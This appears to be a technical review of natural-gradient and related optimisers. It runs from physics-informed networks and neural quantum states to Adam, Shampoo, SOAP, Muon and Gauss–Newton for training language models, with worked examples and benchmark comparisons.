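Müller and Zeinhofer compared the optimisers on a laptop graphics card. Their network for the two-dimensional Poisson equation had one hidden layer of 64 units and 257 weights in all. They used 900 sample points inside the square and 120 on its boundary. The table gives the median relative error over ten random starts and the time per run. BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, builds an approximate Hessian from successive gradients.

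| Method | Poisson error | Time | Heat equation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 1 h | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 1 h 12 min |
| Adam | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | about 2 h | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2 h 6 min |
| BFGS | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 min | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 36 min |
| Energy natural gradient | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 43 s | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 min 48 s |

A natural gradient step took two to three times as long as an Adam step, but 500 steps were enough for the Poisson equation, compared with 200,000 for Adam. Because the network is nonlinear, the program searched for the best η between 0 and 1 at every step. On a five-dimensional Poisson equation with fresh random sample points at each step, the natural gradient was again about 100 times more accurate than the other methods.

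The worst of the ten heat equation runs failed, ending with a relative error of 0.56, but some initial training with gradient descent or Adam usually prevented such failures. The method also became slow on larger networks. With three hidden layers and about 5,000 weights, one step took 1.1 minutes, up from 0.09 seconds. The test problems have simple, known solutions, so the results compare ways of training a network but don't show that a network is better than a conventional solver.

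### Stochastic reconfiguration for quantum states

A system of n quantum spins has 2ⁿ configurations, since each spin can point up or down. The system's state assigns each configuration x a number ψ(x), called its amplitude, and the probability of observing x is proportional to |ψ(x)|². No computer can list the roughly 10³⁰ amplitudes of 100 spins, but a network can compute ψ(x) for any given x. The network is usually trained to represent the ground state, which has the lowest energy. The training program samples configurations from the network's probability distribution and uses them to estimate the energy and its gradient.

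Small differences in energy matter here. *A simple linear algebra identity to optimize Large-Scale Neural Network Quantum States* (2023) lists results for one benchmark, on which a 2019 network with 7,676 parameters reached an energy of −0.49516 and a 2023 network with 146,320 parameters reached −0.497627, about half a percent lower.

Stochastic reconfiguration, the standard optimiser in this field, approximates imaginary-time evolution, which multiplies the part of the state with energy E_k by e^(−τE_k). As τ grows, the parts with higher energies shrink fastest, and only the ground state remains, provided the initial state contained some of it. A network can't represent every state, so it can't follow this evolution exactly. Stochastic reconfiguration therefore picks the parameter change d that comes closest to it over a short time δτ.

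Let O be a matrix with one row per sampled configuration, containing the derivatives of log ψ minus their averages, and let ε be the vector of desired changes in log ψ, both divided by the square root of the number of samples. For a real-valued network, the best d minimises ‖Od − ε‖², so

Sd = Oᵀε, with S = OᵀO.

*A Kaczmarz-inspired approach to accelerate the optimization of neural network wavefunctions* (2024) gives the energy gradient as −2Oᵀε/δτ. The solution is therefore d = −½δτS⁻¹∇L, a natural gradient step with S as the metric.

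If the amplitudes are real, the Fisher information matrix F equals 4S. The probabilities are ψ² divided by their sum, so each derivative of the log-probability is twice the difference between the derivative of log |ψ| and its average. Complex amplitudes also have phases, which don't affect the probabilities. For example, if two configurations have amplitudes 1/√2 and e^(iφ)/√2, both probabilities are ½ for every φ, so the Fisher information for φ is zero. The energy may still depend on φ, and S is ¼ here because it also measures changes in phase. *Empowering deep neural quantum states through efficient optimization* (2023) calls S the quantum metric and relates it to the Fubini–Study distance between quantum states.

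Unlike the metric in the energy natural gradient, S contains no information about the curvature of the loss. It corrects the distortion the network introduces, but training is still only as fast as imaginary-time evolution. For example, if the second-lowest energy is only 0.01 above the lowest, reducing the unwanted part a thousandfold takes τ = 691. Müller and Zeinhofer make a similar distinction for differential equations, where the method approximates gradient descent with a fixed function-space metric and Newton's method with the energy metric.

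Stochastic reconfiguration is still a clear improvement over the plain gradient. *Symmetries and many-body excited states with neural-network quantum states* (2018) found that it outperformed stochastic gradient descent, especially for states above the ground state. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) calls it less sensitive to the learning rate. Its drawback is the size of the matrix S, which has one row and one column per parameter. This was not a problem for older, hand-designed wave functions, which had about ten to a few hundred parameters.

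### Solving a system the size of the batch

With N samples and P parameters, J has N rows and P columns. The damped step requires (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀr, where r is the vector of residuals. To simplify it, multiply out two products:

(JᵀJ + λI)Jᵀ = JᵀJJᵀ + λJᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI).

Multiplying by the inverse of the first bracket on the left and of the last bracket on the right gives

(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

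The left side requires inverting a P × P matrix, and the right side only an N × N matrix. For example, let J = (2, 1), r = 3 and λ = 1. On the left, we invert [[5, 2], [2, 2]] and get (1, 0.5). On the right, JJᵀ + λ is the number 6, so the result is (2, 1) × 3/6, which is also (1, 0.5).

The table compares the two forms for a million parameters and 1,000 samples.

| | Left-hand form | Right-hand form |
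|---|---|---|
| Entries in the matrix | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| Memory at 8 bytes per entry | 8 terabytes | 8 megabytes |
| Multiplications to form the matrix | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² |
| Multiplications to solve the system | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |

Forming the matrix now takes most of the arithmetic, and the total falls by a factor of about 300,000. The step is the same apart from rounding errors. Computing it still takes on the order of a thousand times as much arithmetic as computing the gradient alone, and J has a billion entries.

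*Empowering deep neural quantum states through efficient optimization* introduced this approach to quantum states under the name minSR. It rests on the assumption that a large network can reach a low energy even with relatively few samples per step. In *Improving Energy Natural Gradient Descent through Woodbury, Momentum, and Randomization*, Guzmán-Cordero, Dangel and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to differential equations. They trained networks of up to a million parameters on consumer hardware, and their methods reached the same error as the original energy natural gradient up to 75 times faster.

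The smaller matrix has a disadvantage. K-FAC can average its curvature factors over many batches, but JJᵀ describes only the current batch, and the next batch has different rows. Guzmán-Cordero and colleagues therefore adopted SPRING, a form of momentum from the 2024 paper on neural network wavefunctions. It chooses the new step φ to

minimise ‖Jφ − r‖² + λ‖φ − μφ_prev‖²,

where φ_prev is the previous step, μ is a number below 1, and the parameters move by −ηφ. Ordinary damping pulls the step towards zero. SPRING pulls it towards the previous step, so in directions about which the current batch contains no information, the method continues as before at a slightly reduced rate. This sped up convergence and removed the need for a line search. Guzmán-Cordero and colleagues also tried replacing JJᵀ with a random low-rank approximation, but this helped mainly in the early phase of low-dimensional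 problems with large batches.

Jnini and Vella (2025), in *Dual Natural Gradient Descent for Scalable Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks with up to 12.8 million parameters on one graphics card. Their final errors were one to three orders of magnitude below those of Adam, stochastic gradient descent and quasi-Newton methods. They build JJᵀ block by block to avoid storing the full J in memory, and for very large batches they use an iterative solver that doesn't form JJᵀ. They also add a geodesic correction like Song and colleagues', but reuse the factorised matrix from the first solve, so the correction adds very little computation.

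Related methods now handle systems that change randomly over time. *Nonequilibrium Dynamics of Simple Exclusion Processes Across Dimensions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies particles that hop between the sites of a lattice, with at most one particle per site. A network represents the probability of every arrangement, and a natural gradient method refits it at each time step. To save computation, the method splits the matrix of derivatives into blocks. Liu and colleagues tracked a 10 × 10 lattice on a single graphics card and extended the calculations to three dimensions.

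### The search for unstable fluid singularities

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used a nearly exact Gauss–Newton method to search for smooth fluid flows whose gradients become infinite in finite time, a problem that needs extreme precision. Such a singularity is unstable if the slightest disturbance of the initial flow prevents it, which makes it very hard to find by simulating the flow forward in time. The team instead used coordinates that zoom in on the singularity as it forms. The flow doesn't change in these coordinates, so a network only has to solve a steady equation and find the number that sets the rate of zooming.

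The precision matters because a numerical solution can be the starting point for a proof. Mathematicians use computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to show that an exact solution exists near the approximate one. This works only if the residual is small enough, and earlier physics-informed networks typically reached errors of about 10⁻³, which were too large for such proofs.

The networks had between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of parameters, so Wang and colleagues could store the full P × P matrix. They estimated it with a running average over many steps, which is difficult with the N × N form. Because the estimate is noisy, a full step with η = 1 would be unsafe, so the program computed the step size and momentum at each step from a quadratic model, as K-FAC does. This made each step take two to three times as much computation.

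For the first unstable solution of a one-dimensional model equation, the largest residual fell to about 10⁻⁸ in 50,000 steps, which took roughly three hours on an A100 graphics card. Adam followed by L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that needs less memory, converged much more slowly and gave a worse solution. A second network, trained to correct the first network's remaining error, then lowered the residual to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the hardware's numerical precision. Its task is easier because the equation for a tiny correction is almost linear.

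Wang and colleagues also found three unstable solutions for flow through a porous material and three for the Boussinesq equations, which describe flows driven by differences in density. Their success also depended on the design of the network. They built in each solution's known symmetries and its decay at large distances, and used patterns from early runs to redesign the network. They do not claim that their method is faster than others or that their networks are general-purpose equation solvers. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), uses the same kind of optimiser and notes that the original approach often had difficulty with the steep gradients of the more unstable solutions.

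### Bad directions, local minima and momentum

*Natural gradient descent with momentum* (Nouy and Somacal, 2026) describes limits that apply even to an exact natural gradient. A long step can miss its target, as on the Rosenbrock function, because the outputs don't change linearly with the parameters. If the loss isn't quadratic in the function, as with the log loss, even the ideal function-space step may not point at the minimum. Random samples and damping add errors to the direction.

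A local minimum is a more basic obstacle, because the gradient there is zero and no choice of metric can produce a step. Suppose a model with one parameter has the outputs (θ, θ²), the target is (1, 2), and the loss is half the squared distance. At θ = −1 the outputs are (−1, 1), so the ideal correction is (2, 1). The model can move its outputs only along (1, −2), which is perpendicular to this correction, so the projection and the gradient are both zero. The loss at this point is 2.5, compared with 0.08 at the best point, θ = 1.37.

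Momentum can carry the parameter past such a point. Starting from θ = −2 with η = 1, natural gradient descent settles at −1. If each step also includes 0.8 times the previous one, θ passes the barrier at −0.37 on the third step and eventually reaches 1.37. With a factor of 0.5, θ turns back and settles at −1.

When the metric varies, reusing the old parameter step is not quite consistent, because the same parameter change now has a different effect on the function. The natural heavy-ball method of Nouy and Somacal takes the previous step's effect on the function and projects it onto the changes the network can make at its new position. For a least-squares loss, the update is

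θ ← θ + βG⁺JᵀJ_prev d_prev − ηG⁺∇L,

where d_prev is the previous step and J_prev is the Jacobian at the previous position. A simpler version uses βd_prev directly, much as SPRING does. Nouy and Somacal prove that the resulting error is proportional to the curvature of the set of functions and to the square of the previous step's length. They also construct versions of Nesterov's method, which evaluates the gradient after the momentum move instead of before it.

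They tested these methods on four small problems:

- **Predicting a chaotic time series** with ten hidden units. The momentum methods generally needed less than half the steps and half the time of natural gradient descent, although one Nesterov version was no faster.
- **Separating two classes** arranged in nine clusters. Momentum roughly halved the number of steps and saved about 20% of the time. One Nesterov version diverged until they halved its momentum.
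- **A linear equation for drift and diffusion**, with two hidden layers of five units. The steps and the time both fell by about half.
- **A nonlinear reaction–diffusion equation** with a similar network. The heavy-ball methods helped, but the Nesterov versions diverged or gave no improvement until they reduced the momentum by a quarter.

These gains may come simply from longer steps, rather than from better directions or escapes from local minima. Nouy and Somacal capped the step size η at 0.1, a tenth of the full Gauss–Newton step for a squared-error loss, and set the momentum coefficient β to 0.5 in the heavy-ball methods. When successive steps point the same way, this momentum doubles their length, which alone would halve the number of steps. They acknowledge that their step-size rule makes the early phase slower than a tuned learning rate would. In the classification test, a line search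 needed fewer steps than their methods but took twice as long. They leave open how the methods behave with small random batches, where errors in the estimated direction are largest.

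## Training large language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training minimises the log loss of its predictions. A model with a billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. Harvey (2025) points out in *Some Comments and Discussion on Natural Gradient Methods* that each entry is an average over the data. Computing the matrix therefore takes work proportional to the number of examples times the square of the number of parameters.

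Solving a system the size of the batch, which makes nearly exact steps possible for physical equations, doesn't help with large language models. Even with only one row per token, a batch of a million tokens would give JJᵀ 10¹² entries, and J would have 10¹⁵ for a model with a billion parameters.

Common optimisers store far less than the full metric. Adam keeps one scale per parameter, Shampoo and SOAP keep two matrices per layer, and Muon keeps no metric.

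### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

The update is

θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The metric matrix is diagonal, with entries √v + ε.

If a parameter's gradient is constant, m/√v equals the gradient's sign, so it is 1 whether the gradient is 10 or 0.1. Adam then behaves like steepest descent with the length of a step defined as its largest absolute entry. *Mousse* (2026) describes Adam's measure of distance as approximately a weighted version of this norm.

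Noise in the gradient shortens the average step. If the gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, v settles near 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the average step is about 0.45η, compared with η without noise.

How well dividing by √v corrects the stretch depends on where the gradients come from. On a quadratic loss whose valley runs along a parameter axis, a parameter with curvature h and error e has gradient h·e. If the errors are about equally large in all directions, √v is proportional to h, and dividing by it corrects the whole stretch. Near the minimum of a well-fitted log loss, the gradient is mostly noise from the choice of examples, with variance proportional to h. Then √v is proportional to √h, and dividing by it only reduces the condition number κ to √κ.

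Like any diagonal metric, Adam's can't correct a valley that runs at an angle to the parameter axes.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo uses the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix W. Write D for the gradient with respect to W. Shampoo keeps one matrix R for the rows and one matrix C for the columns:

R ← βR + (1 − β)DDᵀ, C ← βC + (1 − β)DᵀD.

The original version adds up these products without the decay β. The update is

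W ← W − ηR^(-1/4) D C^(-1/4).

R and C each contain products of two gradients, so their fourth roots together divide by the gradient's scale once, as √v does in Adam. Shampoo still has a true metric, because the squared length of a weight change ΔW, which is the trace of ΔWᵀR^(1/4)ΔW C^(1/4), comes from an inner product.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. An exact metric for this layer would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while R and C together have 34 million. Unlike K-FAC, Shampoo builds its two factors from D alone, so it needs no sampled labels or extra backward pass.

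SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates that Shampoo finds. Let E_R and E_C be matrices whose columns are the eigenvectors of R and C. SOAP rotates the gradient, applies Adam to each entry, and rotates the result back:

W ← W − ηE_R Adam(E_RᵀDE_C) E_Cᵀ.

If both rotations are the identity, the method is ordinary Adam. On the tilted quadratic, with the two parameters written as a 2 × 1 matrix, gradients from evenly scattered starting points give an R proportional to H². Its eigenvectors are the two diagonals, one along the valley and one across it. In these coordinates the valley runs along an axis, so a separate scale for each coordinate is enough.

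In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained language models at NVIDIA with very large batches and found the standard SOAP program unstable. To save computation, it updates the eigenvectors that define its rotations only every ten steps or so, and leaves the newest gradient out of the update. In a model with 621 million parameters, this caused temporary spikes in the loss, and at 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Updating the eigenvectors at every step and including the newest gradient removed the spikes, but neither change was enough alone. Estimating R and C in a way that reduces their condition numbers to their square roots made training more stable still.

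### Muon

Muon keeps only a running sum of gradients and changes its shape before each step:

M ← βM + D, W ← W − ηUVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ.

The last equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits M into a sum of parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each part responds to inputs along one direction vᵢ and moves the layer's output along one direction uᵢ, with a strength given by the singular value σᵢ. Muon sets every singular value to 1 and keeps the directions. For square matrices, the result is orthogonal, so this operation is called orthogonalisation.

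Take the gradient diag(10, 0.1), with no momentum. Muon's update direction is −diag(1, 1). Adam's first step would be the same, because it keeps only the signs. The two methods differ once we rotate the example by 45°. The gradient is then

D = [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]],

which has the same singular values. Adam's first step is along −[[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has singular values 2 and 0, so the weak direction disappears altogether. Muon's update direction is still −diag(1, 1), which treats the two directions equally.

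Computing a singular value decomposition for every layer at every step would take too long. Muon instead divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and applies a polynomial several times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

Each round of this Newton–Schulz iteration leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value *s* into *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. It needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics cards do quickly. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the coefficients (*a*, *b*, *c*) for one large model. The first eight rounds use (3.4445, −4.7750, 2.0315), which raise small singular values quickly, and the last two use (2, −1.5, 0.5), which settle the values at 1.

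For diag(10, 0.1), the singular values start at about 1 and 0.01. The smaller one grows to 0.034, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09 over the first four rounds. After eight rounds both are between 1.08 and 1.09, and after ten both equal 1 to four decimal places.

Each early round multiplies very small singular values by at most 3.4445, so five rounds raise a value of 10⁻⁵ only to about 0.005. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes this as the key limitation of the iteration. In practice, Muon therefore equalises the stronger directions but leaves the weakest ones small.

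### Steepest descent under the spectral norm

Muon's direction is steepest under a particular measure of distance. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is also the most by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. We want the weight change Δ with spectral norm at most 1 that lowers the linearised loss most:

minimise tr(DᵀΔ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1.

Here tr(DᵀΔ) is the sum of the products of matching entries, the matrix form of gᵀd. Substituting D = Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ gives

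tr(DᵀΔ) = Σσᵢ(uᵢᵀΔvᵢ).

Each uᵢ and vᵢ has length 1, and Δ cannot lengthen vᵢ, so every bracket is at least −1 and the sum is at least −Σσᵢ. Choosing Δ = −UVᵀ makes every bracket exactly −1 and reaches this bound, so −UVᵀ is a steepest descent direction.

If we penalise the step's squared spectral norm instead of fixing the norm, the step is −η(Σσᵢ)UVᵀ, as *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) shows. Muon drops the factor Σσᵢ, so its steps don't shrink as the gradient shrinks, and the training program has to lower η over time.

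No metric matrix can produce the spectral norm. If a norm comes from an inner product, any A and B must satisfy

‖A + B‖² + ‖A − B‖² = 2‖A‖² + 2‖B‖².

Muon is steepest descent under the spectral norm, which does not come from a Riemannian metric. A Riemannian metric defines an inner product at each point, and any norm that comes from an inner product satisfies the parallelogram law, ‖A + B‖² + ‖A − B‖² = 2‖A‖² + 2‖B‖². The spectral norm violates this law. For A = diag(1, 0) and B = diag(0, 1), the matrices A, B, A + B and A − B all have spectral norm 1, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 4.

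It is still closely related to Shampoo. Khona and colleagues note that without averaging,

(DDᵀ)^(-1/4) D (DᵀD)^(-1/4) = UVᵀ.

For diag(10, 0.1), both fourth-root factors are diag(0.316, 3.16), and multiplying by one on each side gives diag(1, 1). This expresses a single Muon step as multiplication by a positive-definite matrix, but that matrix depends on the current gradient, so it does not define a Riemannian metric, which may depend only on the parameters.

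The spectral norm still measures a weight change by its effect on outputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) points out that an orthogonalised step of size η changes a layer's output by at most η times the length of its input. The metric behind FOOF, which Benzing used to explain K-FAC's speed, measures the average change in outputs over the training data. The spectral norm instead measures the largest change over all inputs of a given length, so it needs no data but ignores correlations between the inputs.

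Steepest descent under general norms is older than Muon, which Jordan and others introduced in 2024. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), Kelner and others developed such methods in 2014 for a network flow problem, and Carlson and others applied the spectral norm to neural networks in 2015.

### When equal steps help

In the example, Muon's step of −diag(1, 1) lowers the linearised loss by 10.1. The plain gradient step, scaled to the same spectral norm, is −diag(1, 0.01) and lowers it by 10.001. The difference is about 1%, so any large benefit from Muon's step has to come from the curvature of the loss.

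Suppose the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and both weights are too high by 0.1. The gradient is then diag(10, 0.1). A Muon step with η = 0.1 lowers both weights by 0.1 and lands on the minimum. A plain gradient step that fully corrects the first weight removes only 1% of the error in the second.

Now suppose both curvatures are 10, and the errors are 1 and 0.01. The gradient is the same as before, but a plain gradient step now heads straight for the minimum. A Muon step with η = 1 reduces the first weight's error to 0 but changes the second's from 0.01 to −0.99. Equal steps help when a gradient is weak because the curvature is low, but do harm when it is weak because the weight is already nearly right.

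They also amplify noise. If the true gradient is diag(10, 0) and the random choice of examples makes it diag(10, 0.1), Muon turns the 0.1 into a full-sized step in a random direction.

Momentum reduces the problem if the weak direction contains some signal. Suppose its true gradient is 0.1, the noise in each batch has a standard deviation of 0.2, and we ignore noise in the other entries. A single batch then gives the right sign 69% of the time. Momentum with β = 0.9 lowers the noise relative to the signal by a factor of 4.4, which raises this to about 98.5%. Larger batches also reduce the noise, so Muon should benefit more from them than Adam, which already shortens its steps in noisy directions.

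Equal singular values may not be what makes Muon fast. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that updates with random or inverted singular values work just as well. If this holds for large models, the spectral norm explains the direction of Muon's updates but not why Muon is fast.

### Harvey's induced metric

Harvey proposes a metric that is Riemannian and needs almost no extra computation or memory. It comes from the usual picture of a loss landscape, in which the loss is the height of a surface above the parameters. A small step d moves by d horizontally and by gᵀd vertically, so its squared length along the surface is

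dᵀd + (gᵀd)² = dᵀ(I + ggᵀ)d.

This is another pullback metric. Its inverse requires no stored matrix, because

(I + ggᵀ)⁻¹g = g/(1 + gᵀg).

For a gradient with entries 10 and 0.1, the formula divides both entries by about 101. In this simplest form, the metric shortens steps where the gradient is large but doesn't change their direction, so it can't correct a loss landscape that is much steeper in some directions than in others.

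Harvey reports a slight improvement over Adam and describes the choice of metric as geometrically arbitrary. The induced metric measures how far a step moves along the loss surface. This distance depends on the scale of the loss and does not directly measure how the model's predictions change.

### How much an exact metric could gain

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance these approximations lose. They trained language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters using the full Gauss–Newton matrix. Since this matrix equals the Fisher matrix for a language model's log loss, the experiment also tests the full natural gradient.

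They never stored the matrix. At each step they replaced the model with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, as in the Gauss–Newton derivation for the Rosenbrock function. They minimised this approximation with many small Muon steps, which need only products of the Jacobian with vectors. They then used a line search on the true loss to choose how far to move. Training was unstable without the line search.

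Abreu and colleagues compared how many steps each method needed to bring the 150-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.25. They gave each method a batch so large that increasing it further would hardly reduce the number of steps.

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 |
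| Muon | 40 million | about 860 |

SOAP took 5.4 times as many steps as the full method, and Muon took 16 times as many. The layerwise version, which ignores interactions between layers, took only 1.4 times as many. This supports the first assumption behind K-FAC, that treating each layer separately loses little. It also suggests that most of SOAP's disadvantage comes from how it approximates each layer's matrix.

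Another variant kept the linear model but replaced the quadratic approximation of the loss with the exact log loss. This made little difference, so the quadratic approximation was not an important limitation.

Gauss–Newton's advantage depends on the batch size. When every method trained on the same 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss–Newton reached similar losses with batches of up to 4 million tokens. Gauss–Newton was clearly better only with larger batches. At 120 million tokens per batch, it reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of data with batches of 1.2 million tokens.

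Gauss–Newton took fewer steps but more computation. With 240 million tokens per batch, each Gauss–Newton step contained about 1,800 sequential Muon steps. Abreu and colleagues describe their implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the difference was much larger in their fixed-data runs. For the 150-million-parameter model, those runs took one to three days on four H100 graphics cards with Gauss–Newton, and 6 to 20 hours on one card with the standard optimisers. Gauss–Newton therefore used about fifteen times as much graphics card time. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a way to find out what is possible, and do not propose it for practical use.

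The results seem to conflict with Benzing's, in which K-FAC beat the exact natural gradient. However, the inner Muon steps only approximate the Gauss–Newton step, and each round started from the previous solution. Both the approximation and the starting point can act like damping and momentum. Muon also worked better than AdamW for these inner steps, so some of the gain may come from Muon's geometry. The experiment is good evidence that current optimisers could be improved on at very large batches, but weaker evidence that the exact inverse matrix is the best preconditioner.

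### Controlled comparisons of optimisers

Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that poor tuning of AdamW explains much of the reported speedup. Several of the papers used a training recipe from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW train up to twice as fast.

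Wen and colleagues compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time until no change improved the loss noticeably. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data, and extrapolated the best settings to the largest model. They measured each alternative's speed-up by estimating how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

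No method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The optimisers that multiply the gradient by matrices, including Muon and SOAP, were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters. Well-tuned optimisers that scale each parameter separately had an average speed-up of less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up for Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times, and a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum did almost as well.

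The remaining gain in loss did not improve benchmark scores. On ten language benchmarks, the 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon. A curve fitted to the smaller runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter.

The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was the best of the matrix methods up to about 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP overtook it with longer training. Wen and colleagues suggest that SOAP's running average of squared gradients becomes more useful late in training. This fits the example with noise, since SOAP shortens its steps in unreliable directions and Muon does not.

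Small differences in method can reverse such results. At twice the best learning rate, SOAP lost its advantage over Mars, a variant of Adam. Loss curves may also cross when the learning rate falls near the end of training, so comparing unfinished runs is misleading. Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and others, ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results largely to batch size. The most carefully tuned runs in Semenov's benchmark used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in Wen's, so gradient noise mattered more.

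A later paper, *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), compares the methods' memory and time requirements as well as their gains. The table gives memory and time relative to AdamW, and the times are for the largest model.

| Optimiser | Loss, 124M | Loss, 350M | Loss, 760M | Optimiser memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
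| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

SOAP had the lowest loss at every size, but each step took more than twice as long as with AdamW. Muon achieved most of the improvement with half as much memory as AdamW. The paper's proposed optimiser, a reduced form of SOAP, came close to SOAP's loss with half as much memory as SOAP and a step time similar to Muon's.

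Khona and colleagues tested much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters and used 3 billion per token. Trained on 3 trillion tokens in batches of 25 million, it reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW. Its average score on mathematics tests was 82.5% with Muon and 79.7% with AdamW, but its coding scores were the same with both.

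The difference grew with the batch size, as AdamW became unstable or inefficient while Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. The improved version of SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the training run. Muon also did slightly better with an exact singular value decomposition than with Newton–Schulz, which suggests that accurate equalisation helps a little.

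These results count against the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears at 7 billion parameters, but the two studies differ in more than model size. Khona and colleagues used far larger batches, which favours Muon. They also set the learning rates so that the typical size of a weight change was the same for each method, rather than tuning each optimiser separately.

Their largest comparison, on a 72-billion-parameter model, is also confounded, because the Muon run used batches twice as large as the AdamW run's and was the only one to increase its batch size gradually at the start. The Muon run had a lower loss and scored higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

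AdamW's learning rate can also be a poor choice for Muon in fine-tuning, where a trained model learns from a smaller set of examples. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best rate was about a third of AdamW's.

### What developers report using

When Wen and colleagues wrote their study, AdamW was still the standard for large models, and they named Kimi K2 as the notable exception. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the trillion-parameter model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. Its developers used MuonClip, a version of Muon with an extra rule that prevents instability in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens.

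More recent models from the same company and others also use Muon. The announcement of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 describes a variant called Per-Head Muon (Kimi, 2026), which optimises each of the parallel parts of an attention layer, called heads, independently. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using Muon for most of the model because it converged faster and made training more stable. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as trained with Muon. These examples don't show what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic use.

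DeepSeek-V4's developers rescale Muon's steps to reuse settings from AdamW. The entries of an orthogonalised matrix with n rows and k columns have a typical size of 1/√max(n, k). Multiplying the matrix by √max(n, k) brings this to 1, and multiplying by a further constant matches the size of AdamW's steps. Khona and colleagues use a constant of about 0.2, which is roughly the typical size of AdamW's m/√v when the gradients are mostly noise.

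Muon is also harder to spread over many graphics cards. AdamW treats every weight separately, so each card can update any part of a matrix, whereas Muon and SOAP need the whole matrix. Khona and colleagues therefore assign complete layers to different cards, and each card sends its updated weights to the others while the next calculation is running.

Models trained with Muon still use AdamW for some parameters. In DeepSeek-V4, these include the normalisation weights, the embedding table (which assigns a vector to each token) and the final layer (which predicts the next token). The spectral norm measures a step by the largest change it makes over all possible input vectors, which suits a layer that may receive any vector. It is a poor measure for an embedding table because the model looks up one row of the table at a time.
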